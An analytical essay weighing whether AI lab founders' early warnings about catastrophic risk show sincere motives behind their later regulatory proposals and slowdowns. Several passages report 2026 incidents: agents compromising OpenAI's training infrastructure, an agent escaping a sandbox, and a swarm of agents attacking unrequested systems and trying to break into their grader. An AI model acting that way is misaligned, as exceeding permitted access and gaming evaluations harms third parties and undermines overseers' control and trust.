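An early belief helps to explain a later warning only if the founder still held it when giving the warning. Someone who feared AI in 2015, stopped worrying in 2018 and found the old language useful in 2023 would have left the same blog posts as someone who worried throughout. If one worried person in twenty stopped worrying each year, about two thirds would still be worried after eight years (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66) and 57 per cent after eleven. Nobody knows the true rate for founders, but old statements become somewhat weaker evidence over time unless newer statements support them.

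Founders can also keep a belief but drop the policy that went with it. When they change what they say, they may have learned something about AI, have more to gain or lose, or be talking to different people. Dates sometimes help to distinguish these explanations, because an event can't have caused a statement that came before it.

### Altman in the Senate

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman asked for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Licensing went further than his 2015 proposals, which also included a new agency, safeguards and outside review but let developers start work without permission.

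Altman was much vaguer about the danger before the Senate than he had been in writing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer, and Gary Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear. Given a chance to reply, Altman said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", a phrase that doesn't specify the kind of harm.

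Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They wrote about "existential risk" and compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading laboratories could agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult"; Altman had told Musk much the same in 2015. On 30 May Altman signed the one-sentence statement about extinction.

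The difference between the hearing and the post almost certainly comes from the audience, because nothing is known to have happened in those two weeks that would have changed Altman's mind about AI or his financial interest in it. He left extinction out when he spoke to lawmakers, which counts against the view that he used the fear of it to win favourable laws. He may have been afraid of sounding absurd. One reader of the post, who took the danger seriously, thought his avoidance of the subject at the hearing felt dishonest.

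Two years later Altman argued against the policy he had proposed to the Senate. On 8 May 2025 he told its commerce committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The following month he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the arrival of superintelligence would probably feel "impressive but manageable". In 2015 he had warned that progress might look slow and then "go vertical". In the 2025 essay he wrote that progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, but is one smooth curve.

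He still discussed the danger. His plan began with solving the alignment problem, which he defined as being able to guarantee that AI systems work towards what people really want in the long term. But his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, a much narrower harm than a machine that wipes out humanity for its resources.

In the same year, Altman explained why he had founded OpenAI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said he had always believed that AGI would be one of the most exciting and positive things anyone could work on, if people could build it and make it "a net good force in the world". This doesn't contradict the 2015 posts, since he had never denied the benefits. But he had once written that a good outcome was not the default, and by 2025 he expressed that fear only as a condition on his optimism.

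New evidence doesn't explain this softening very well. Altman did offer some, writing that the approach of superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But by his own argument of 2015, quiet years should not have reassured him much. In the same essay he also described "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI, which he had once expected to make progress suddenly become very fast. At the time, OpenAI was trying to become a company that investors could own, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation. Altman had reasons to please both investors and senators, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which mattered more.

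### Altman's return to limits

By June 2026, Altman was again talking about a slowdown. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In late July he told reporters that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped word a petition on the subject by staff at several laboratories, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

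In September Altman named two ways in which AI could go very badly (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. Loss of control was the main subject of his 2015 posts. He had written about concentrated power mostly in his emails to Musk, and it does not necessarily threaten human survival.

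Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. This is much stricter than anything he wrote in 2015, when he expected his own proposals to help only a little. A company that took the standard literally could probably not train another large model. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected global governance, so Altman was not simply telling his own government what it wanted to hear. But OpenAI also proposed a form of cooperation that Washington might like, asking the United States to lead the work on global technical standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

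Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. By then, Altman's five proposals of 2015 had had very different outcomes.

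| Proposal of 2015 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Regulators who watch every serious developer | Kept in 2023 as licences and international inspections; the November 2026 plan names no inspector |
| Safeguards beyond "a certain checkpoint" | Kept, with capability or computing power as the measure in 2023 and perplexity in 2026 |
| A first SMI that has almost no effect on the world | Dropped; by 2025 he wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available |
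| Plenty of research money for groups that comply | Not among the main points in 2023, when he described safety as a problem OpenAI and others were working on |
| Working out how people and SMI can live together, perhaps by merging | Kept; in 2025 he expected "the merge" to happen slowly |

The checkpoint is the part Altman has improved most since 2015, when he didn't say what it would measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next in a test passage. A model that gives the right word a one in ten chance every time scores 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words, and better models score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a dangerous model could stay within the limit, because later training can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks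 while hardly improving its predictions.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Altman left similar gaps in 2015.

Altman and Pachocki asked for a body that could slow development in June 2026, before three events at OpenAI that would each have been a good reason to want limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. Some training of its newest models stopped for two weeks. On 7 August it had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack. In September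 it paused training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Since the request came before these events, either Altman and Pachocki had already seen worrying signs in private or they had another reason.

Competition might have been that reason. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and Anthropic had pulled ahead of it in AI coding and in annualised revenue, according to ThePrint. A company that is falling behind has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone. The later incidents can't have caused the June call, but its date doesn't show whether worry or rivalry did.

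In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked that someone should do something about it, implying that Altman could. Altman has done something, and he and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure. The summer restrictions probably set OpenAI back less than one might think, because it moved its computing power to other work. Altman would reply to the joke that a laboratory that stops alone is overtaken by its rivals. This is a fair point, and he also made it to Musk in 2015 as a reason for starting OpenAI.

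### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis has become more worried in public since Google bought his company. In 2015 he told reporters that any technology worth worrying about was decades away. In 2023 he and Legg signed the extinction statement. In a 2026 essay, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", Hassabis expected AI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He wrote that people would need robust safeguards to keep control of AI that improves itself, and that the field was not giving itself enough time to get this right.

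He proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government. It would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and would cover every company whose models passed certain technical benchmarks. At first these companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, but the body could later impose stricter rules and coordinate a slowdown.

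Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a test showed that a model was dangerous. He also thought Hassabis had hidden how bad the disagreement among experts is by writing only that they disagree, when some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5 per cent and others at 50 per cent or more. Other critics noticed that tests before release would miss a model that a company used only internally to build better AI. Hassabis still wrote so cautiously that a reader could have thought he was mainly worried about jobs.

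New evidence explains Hassabis's change better than it explains Altman's in 2025. Hassabis had justified his calm by saying the danger was far off, and it had since come closer. Google still had an interest in not frightening the public, which would have kept him quiet. By 2026, however, a warning from Google no longer stood out, because the heads of rival laboratories were all issuing their own.

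He had also told Mallaby that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, yet he now wanted an outside body with more power than the 2014 ethics board seems to have used. He may have regained some faith in formal oversight. It also matters that the new body's rules would bind Google's rivals, whereas the old board could restrain only Google.

Legg's position has moved least. He has long held to 2028 as his forecast for when AGI might come, but that forecast doesn't cover how dangerous it would be. In 2011 he said that researchers could not do much about safety until they had a concrete idea of how AGI would work. Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025), which lists him among about thirty authors, deals with harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity". He had therefore taken up safety work by 2025, as he had said he would, but a paper from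 a company's own laboratory is not independent evidence of what he privately thinks.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) uses the argument from timing in his own defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that he was working on AI's risks "as early as 2016, long before Anthropic was founded", and linked to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The date is right, but he and his co-authors deliberately kept extinction out of that paper. He also wrote that he joined the field in 2014 for the sake of medicine and came to understand the risks afterwards, though he had spent hours arguing about them with Yudkowsky in October 2013. The 2013 transcript would have been better evidence for his defence than the paper.

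Dario Amodei still believes, as he did in 2017, that careful people should be at the forefront of AI. He now has a theory of how a leading company makes its rivals safer, which he calls the "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so draws its rivals into that race.

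Amodei has changed his mind about speed. In 2017 he wasn't trying to slow AI down, but he began 2026 with an essay warning that superhuman AI could cause civilization-level damage, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a positioning statement. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

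By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's own models were improving nearly twice as fast with such help. His second reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work, which is a case of reward hacking, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

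He also defended his 2023 opposition to a pause. He argued that the models of that time could not deceive people well or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This agrees with his earlier views. In 2013 he wanted people to make AI safe by watching it at work, and in 2017 he thought that ways to make AGI safe might well become clear as it got closer. Someone with those views would want more time once the models were worth studying, so new evidence can explain why he changed his policy even if his underlying belief stayed the same. Under the same reasoning, he could build a company worth more than $1 trillion before he asked anyone to slow down.

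In the November essay he asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of new models, let outsiders test them and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that was too dangerous. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

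Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has delayed pretraining its next generation of models (the long first stage, in which they learn to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a day before the announcement Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival was using the practice that Amodei wants to restrain.

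Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) modelled the steps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and estimated much shorter delays. The delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland and his colleagues would rather pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

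These estimates are compatible with Amodei's, because he estimated how much of its lead Anthropic might lose, while Lifland estimated how much time everyone would gain. If its rivals carry on, a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does the world little good.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so the waits would total 84 days.

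Anthropic's wait is also far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this to pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month, and the week before the announcement they had fallen below their first price of $83. On the morning of the announcement they rose by about 8 per cent, to $98.85. If Amodei still held the roughly 240 million shares reported in the October filing, he became about $1.8 billion richer on paper. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much harm. He had less control over how they would react to his September essay, published weeks before the listing, when alarming them could have cost him a great deal.

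Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Much of what Anthropic did with the extra time would also have made sense to a chief executive who wasn't worried about catastrophic risk. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and any company with such valuable models would want to protect them from theft. The 14-day wait is better evidence of concern than the longer delay, because keeping a company's best researcher away from its most valuable project has no obvious commercial use, though the critics are right that the wait gains very little time.

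## What early concern proves about later motives

When Amodei reminded readers in November 2026 that he had worked on AI's risks since 2016, he left them to decide what the date proved. Most people who cite the founders' old statements do the same. Written out in full, the argument from timing goes like this:

1. The records are authentic, and they are early.
2. In them the speaker expresses fear of a catastrophe.
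3. The speaker gained nothing by expressing it.
4. So the speaker believed it.
5. The belief lasted.
6. So the speaker's later warnings were sincere.

Even if the founders' warnings were sincere, it takes a separate argument to show that concern rather than self-interest shaped the regulation they asked for. Many people assume this without saying so, though it is the hardest part to defend.

Grace wanted to refute the claim that AI executives invented the danger, so she only needed to show that other people were worrying about it before the companies existed. Inferring from this what Altman or Amodei meant in 2023 requires all six steps.

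### What the records contain

Nobody seriously disputes that the main records are genuine. Altman's posts are still on his blog, and his emails to Musk are court exhibits. Quotations of spoken remarks are less reliable. Many people know Altman's early views only from his 2015 joke about the end of the world, which Garrison Lovely quotes in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* without the hedges that appear in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*.

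Legg's and Altman's records express fear of a catastrophe. Amodei chose to cite a paper that avoids the subject of extinction, and Hassabis spent 2015 and 2016 calming reporters. Amodei's defenders can find better evidence in his 2013 argument with MIRI, and Hassabis's defenders can find it in DeepMind's ethics board. But the argument from timing has to be made separately for each founder, because saying that "the AI founders" were worried before the money came overstates how much fear Hassabis's record expresses.

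### Gain and belief

Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman hoped to gain from what he said. In the August 2024 complaint, they contrasted people like Musk, who see AGI as an existential threat, with those like Google and Altman, who see it as a source of profit and power. But the same person can hold both views, and Altman expressed both in a joke, because a machine powerful enough to end humanity would also be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it.

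No court has decided whether Altman feigned his fear. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, and that the jury found he had brought his other claims too late. Dropping the fraud claims doesn't show that they were false, since to win Musk would have had to prove what Altman was thinking in 2015. The wiki also reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been deceptive with senior leaders, though she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive. If she is right, his old posts deserve somewhat less trust than Legg's, but she was describing how he ran a company years after he wrote them.

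Altman's defenders need only show that his likely gain was too small or too uncertain to explain what he wrote. They don't have to show that he gained nothing, since almost everyone who publishes gains something. Their case is plausible for his posts of early 2015, written before he proposed a laboratory to Musk, but much less plausible for the emails that began in May.

Even someone with nothing to gain may be repeating what his friends say rather than what he believes. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk about this in October 2016, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words). He noted that Hawking, Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires" found Bostrom's argument persuasive. Altman moved in that world, and he began his second post by saying that the dangers of machine intelligence had recently been discussed a lot.

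People who pick up an idea from their friends usually believe it. Cegłowski thought the fear was mistaken, but his subtitle would make no sense if the smart people were only pretending. If the founders were following a fashion, there is more reason to doubt how deeply they believed in the risk and how long they would keep believing in it among different people. This doubt applies least to Legg, because in 2008 hardly anyone he worked with thought the subject respectable.

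### From an old belief to a new warning

The evidence that these beliefs lasted is uneven. Legg's beliefs changed little, while Altman sounded much less worried in 2025 than in 2015 or 2026. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators pressured the founders to sound cheerful, though he allows that their views may have changed. By his account, a founder's silence is poor evidence that the founder no longer believes in the risk.

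If Altman was afraid of AI in 2015 and still afraid in 2023, then he believed the extinction statement when he signed it. But critics who ask about his motives usually want to know why he chose to say it at that moment and to that audience. His belief wouldn't settle that question, because someone can believe a thing for years and mention it only when it helps them.

Several critics accept that the founders believed in the risk, or make arguments that don't depend on denying it. Karen Hao told Big Think that OpenAI was born partly out of concern for the future of civilisation and partly out of a desire to beat its competitors. The article adds that even if the company's mission reflected a genuine fear, it has worked as a marketing ploy. Gizmodo called the executives' warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". Old blog posts don't rebut this criticism, because a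 warning can be true and sincerely believed and still be used to sell.

Some remarks are almost impossible to classify. On a podcast in 2025, Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask "what have we done?", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. A frightened man might well say that, but the comparison also puts Altman in the company of the most famous physicists of the twentieth century.

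On the other side, Krueger told the Canadian committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the executives were desperate. He said they were a few years from building something that scares them and wanted someone to step in and defuse the race, but mostly didn't believe anyone could. Lovely quotes an unnamed employee of one of the companies who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. The employee may have been loyal, or reluctant to think badly of colleagues. But private conversations are a better test of sincerity than public statements, because they can't be used to attract customers.

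### The regulation they asked for

A founder who fears extinction has a reason to want some rule, but that fear doesn't determine which one. He could ask for licences, as Altman did in 2023, or for a cap on computing power, a ban on publishing powerful models or a complete halt. Licences would burden small companies most, a ban on publishing would hurt Meta, and a halt would hurt everybody. A founder could sincerely want regulation and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the kind that suits him.

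In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Altman had warned of the danger and Zuckerberg had dismissed it, so if early concern shaped what companies wanted from lawmakers, OpenAI and Meta should have been on different sides. A worried founder can still think a particular bill is bad, but Lovely thought few of the companies' arguments survived the slightest scrutiny.

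The argument from timing can still help here if it is applied to each rule separately. OpenAI's interests cannot explain the ideas Altman published before it existed, but those ideas did not include licences. His second 2015 post also addressed an objection he would later make himself, that regulation would let another country build the machine first. He thought a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of American companies. In 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since China had narrowed the gap and approval before release is more than a little regulation, but the 2015 post is not evidence of his motives for the 2025 testimony.

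Even a slowdown can look self-interested, because rivals who agree to produce less are behaving like a cartel and may profit whether or not the product is dangerous. In September 2026 plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI that made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

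### Leaders who gave no early warning

Lovely points out that most heads of big technology companies played the danger down. This can test the cynical explanation that a commercial stake is enough to make executives warn about AI. If that were true, these executives should have warned as loudly in 2023 as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did.

| Leader | Before 2020 | In 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Signed the extinction statement |
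| Amodei, Anthropic | Took the argument for catastrophe seriously but called it a tail risk | Signed the extinction statement |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Said that worrying technology was decades away | Signed the extinction statement |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Said that the next year's systems were not in the range of existential risk |
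| Bezos, Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" | Said that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Minimised Musk's fears, according to Musk's lawyers | Was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" |
| Huang, Nvidia | By his own account had never worried | Said that AI worked no differently from a microwave |

The simple version of the cynical explanation, that executives warn about AI because they profit from excitement about it, fails this test. Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so Huang had as much to gain from that excitement as anyone, yet he told a reporter there was nothing to fear. The comparison is closer at Microsoft, where the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement and Nadella dismissed the worry, though both had a great deal riding on the company.

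But these leaders had different kinds of stakes. Meta sells advertising, and frightened lawmakers could only harm it. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. So Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to be calm. A reader of Obsolete made a similar point about Microsoft, citing a paper on the politics of open AI. Microsoft could benefit from both GitHub's lobbying to keep open-source AI free of regulation and OpenAI's argument that the most powerful models should stay closed, since it owns GitHub and had invested in OpenAI.

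A better comparison would be with another young laboratory that needed investors and researchers but whose founders had no record of worrying about catastrophic risk. Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, comes close, and its leaders haven't talked about extinction as Altman and Amodei do. But Mistral became known for publishing its models, so it too had a reason to downplay the danger.

The simple version also doesn't fit well with how the founders' statements changed over time. A few months after he signed the extinction statement, Altman said in an interview that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In his September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. The next month Amodei published a long essay on how good the future could be, partly because he had a reputation as a doomer. Both men sounded more hopeful, and their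 companies were worth more than ever. Zuckerberg's statements changed in the opposite direction. Meta set out to build superintelligence itself, and by November 2026 he had spoken of the need to make sure that it "serves rather than endangers us". He may have learned something that made him more concerned, or he may have found that a company building superintelligence has to say something about the danger.

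It is uncertain whether warnings bring in business at all. Fortune (2026) compares Amodei's safety talk with airline advertising, which by the 1930s had unwritten rules against any hint of danger. Passengers don't like to think about safety before a flight, even when the news is good. That is a fair objection to the idea that fear sells AI to the public. Gizmodo answers that the pitch is for investors, governments and the people who buy software for large companies, and was never meant for the public.

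Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post). Senior employees know more about what the models can do, which would explain the pattern, but they also tend to own more shares.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers may make it easier to see how far an old statement can carry anyone. Nobody has measured any of them.

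How far Altman's February 2015 posts should persuade a reader that he believed what he wrote depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the posts are if he believed it than if he didn't. If 30 out of 100 investors with blogs who fear superhuman machine intelligence would publish posts like his, and 10 out of 100 who don't fear it would publish them anyway, to seem interesting or to join a conversation, the likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 10 = 3. A reader who started with even odds that Altman believed it should then move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent confidence.

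Now suppose Altman was already courting Musk as a donor. The posts would then have been useful even to a man who was not afraid, so perhaps 20 of the second hundred would have written them. The ratio falls to 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, which lowers the odds to 3 to 2 and the reader's confidence to 60 per cent.

These figures are for 2015. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the belief lasted until 2023, they fall to 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. Without the posts, the figure for 2023 would have been 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent, so the posts still count in his favour, even though 48 per cent is below the even odds at the start.

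These figures leave out any concern that arose later. A founder who was not worried early on might have become worried by 2023, when there was much more to worry about. If the chance of that was 30 per cent, the two results rise to about 68 and 60 per cent, and the gap between them narrows. The more likely new evidence was to worry everyone, the less we can infer about later motives from who was worried first.

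A sceptic who starts at one in five and applies the likelihood ratio of 3 reaches only 43 per cent for 2015. There is some reason to start higher. In 2016 Grace led a survey of AI experts whose median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, as she recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. At least half of the respondents therefore put the risk near or above the bottom of Legg's range. The survey is less useful for estimating how many people would have ranked AI above every other threat, as Altman did.

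### Selection and dependence

People went looking for Altman's posts after he became famous, but the likelihood ratio of 3 assumes that someone came across them more or less by chance. He had written a great deal by 2015, including a 2014 post in which he thought AI probably wouldn't work. A reader searching for early fear will quote the frightening posts and skip that one. Even a founder who wasn't afraid of AI would quite likely write at least one alarming paragraph if he wrote often enough. Reading everything a founder said in the period would correct for this, but few people who share the quotations have done so.

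Nobody searches the old blogs of founders whose AI companies failed, which matters if warnings helped some laboratories survive. Suppose there are twenty new laboratories, ten with founders who warn of catastrophe and ten without, and each needs a rich backer to survive. If a warning doubles the chance of finding one from 20 to 40 per cent, four of the first ten survive and two of the second. Two thirds of the survivors then have founders who gave early warnings, even if all of those founders were bluffing.

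Another kind of selection favours the founders. As one of Grace's readers pointed out, people who think AI will be a very big deal are more likely both to start a company around it and to have thought about how it could go wrong. So it needn't be suspicious that the heads of all three laboratories talk about the danger. But the same reader also argued that people seldom believe things that are bad for their income, so if all three leaders believe AI is dangerous, that belief may be less inconvenient for them than it looks.

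Some of the records also depend on one another, since Amodei helped Altman with his two posts. Suppose someone counts Altman's posts and Amodei's early statements as separate evidence that the future heads of AI companies took the danger seriously in 2015, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. If Amodei was the source of what Altman wrote, the second record adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 75 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two.

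The more Amodei contributed to the posts, the more they are evidence of his beliefs and the less of Altman's. Altman did ask people who knew the subject to check his argument, which someone seeking attention usually wouldn't bother to do. That counts slightly in his favour, though he might also have wanted those people to think well of him.

### Sincerity and knowledge in the November 2026 lawsuit

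On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups used the old quotations in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco for an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies built the technology knowing that it posed catastrophic risks.

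Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman early on, using his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and his joke from that year about great companies. It says he "announced" the joke, and it leaves out the joke's hedges. It adds that he prepares for survival because AI might attack people. That detail comes from a magazine profile in which he named a synthetic virus first and also mentioned nuclear war. The lawyers are arguing a case, and they make Altman sound more single-minded about AI than he was.

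The plaintiffs can quote Altman's posts to show that he knew about the risk without taking a side in the dispute over his sincerity. Even if he wrote the posts only to impress Musk, he had to understand the argument well enough to write them, so he can't later claim that the risk never occurred to him.

Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies list risks in such filings largely to protect themselves from shareholders who later lose money. That motive is self-interested, but the statement is still good evidence that Anthropic had thought about the danger.

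Altman wrote his posts before OpenAI existed, which makes them convincing evidence of what he believed. That helps his defenders, but it is a problem for the plaintiffs because OpenAI's lawyers could object that he wasn't speaking for the company. The complaint calls him OpenAI's "now-CEO", which more or less concedes this. The plaintiffs would have to argue that he still understood what he had written in February 2015 when he was running the company, and nobody is likely to deny that.

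Altman's posts can also show that he had considered the danger of AI, and perhaps that he believed in it, but not that he knew AI would be dangerous. Cegłowski opened his 2016 talk with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic test, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Altman had nothing comparable in 2015, only a philosopher's argument, some experience of badly behaved programs and a guess.

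The plaintiffs try to close this gap with other evidence. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, citing independent experts and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents are much better evidence than an old blog post because investigators can find out what happened. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, executives' motives can't settle how a very intelligent machine would behave.

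### Building what one fears

Evidence that a founder's early warnings were sincere may make his later conduct look worse. If Altman never believed his warnings, he exaggerated to raise money, which is dishonest but common. If he did believe them, he went on to build something he thought might kill everyone, including billions of people who had no say. Most legal systems and most people judge someone who ignores a known danger more harshly than someone who never saw it.

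Critics press this charge by comparing AI to other industries. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Gizmodo repeats a suggestion that anyone who testifies that they made a tool that could end the world should leave the room in handcuffs. The nonprofits' lawyers write that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

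The founders reply that if AI is inevitable, someone careful should build it first. Legg, Altman and Amodei had all used some version of this argument by 2017. In 2023 Altman added a political version, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too".

The reply is coherent, and it means that building AI is weak evidence that a founder isn't afraid of it. Hao's critical account of OpenAI supports this. She told Democracy Now! that some people at the company expected AGI to bring utopia and others expected it to destroy humanity, and that both groups concluded they had to be the ones to control it. If both hopeful and frightened people build AI, we can't tell which a founder is from the fact that they build it.

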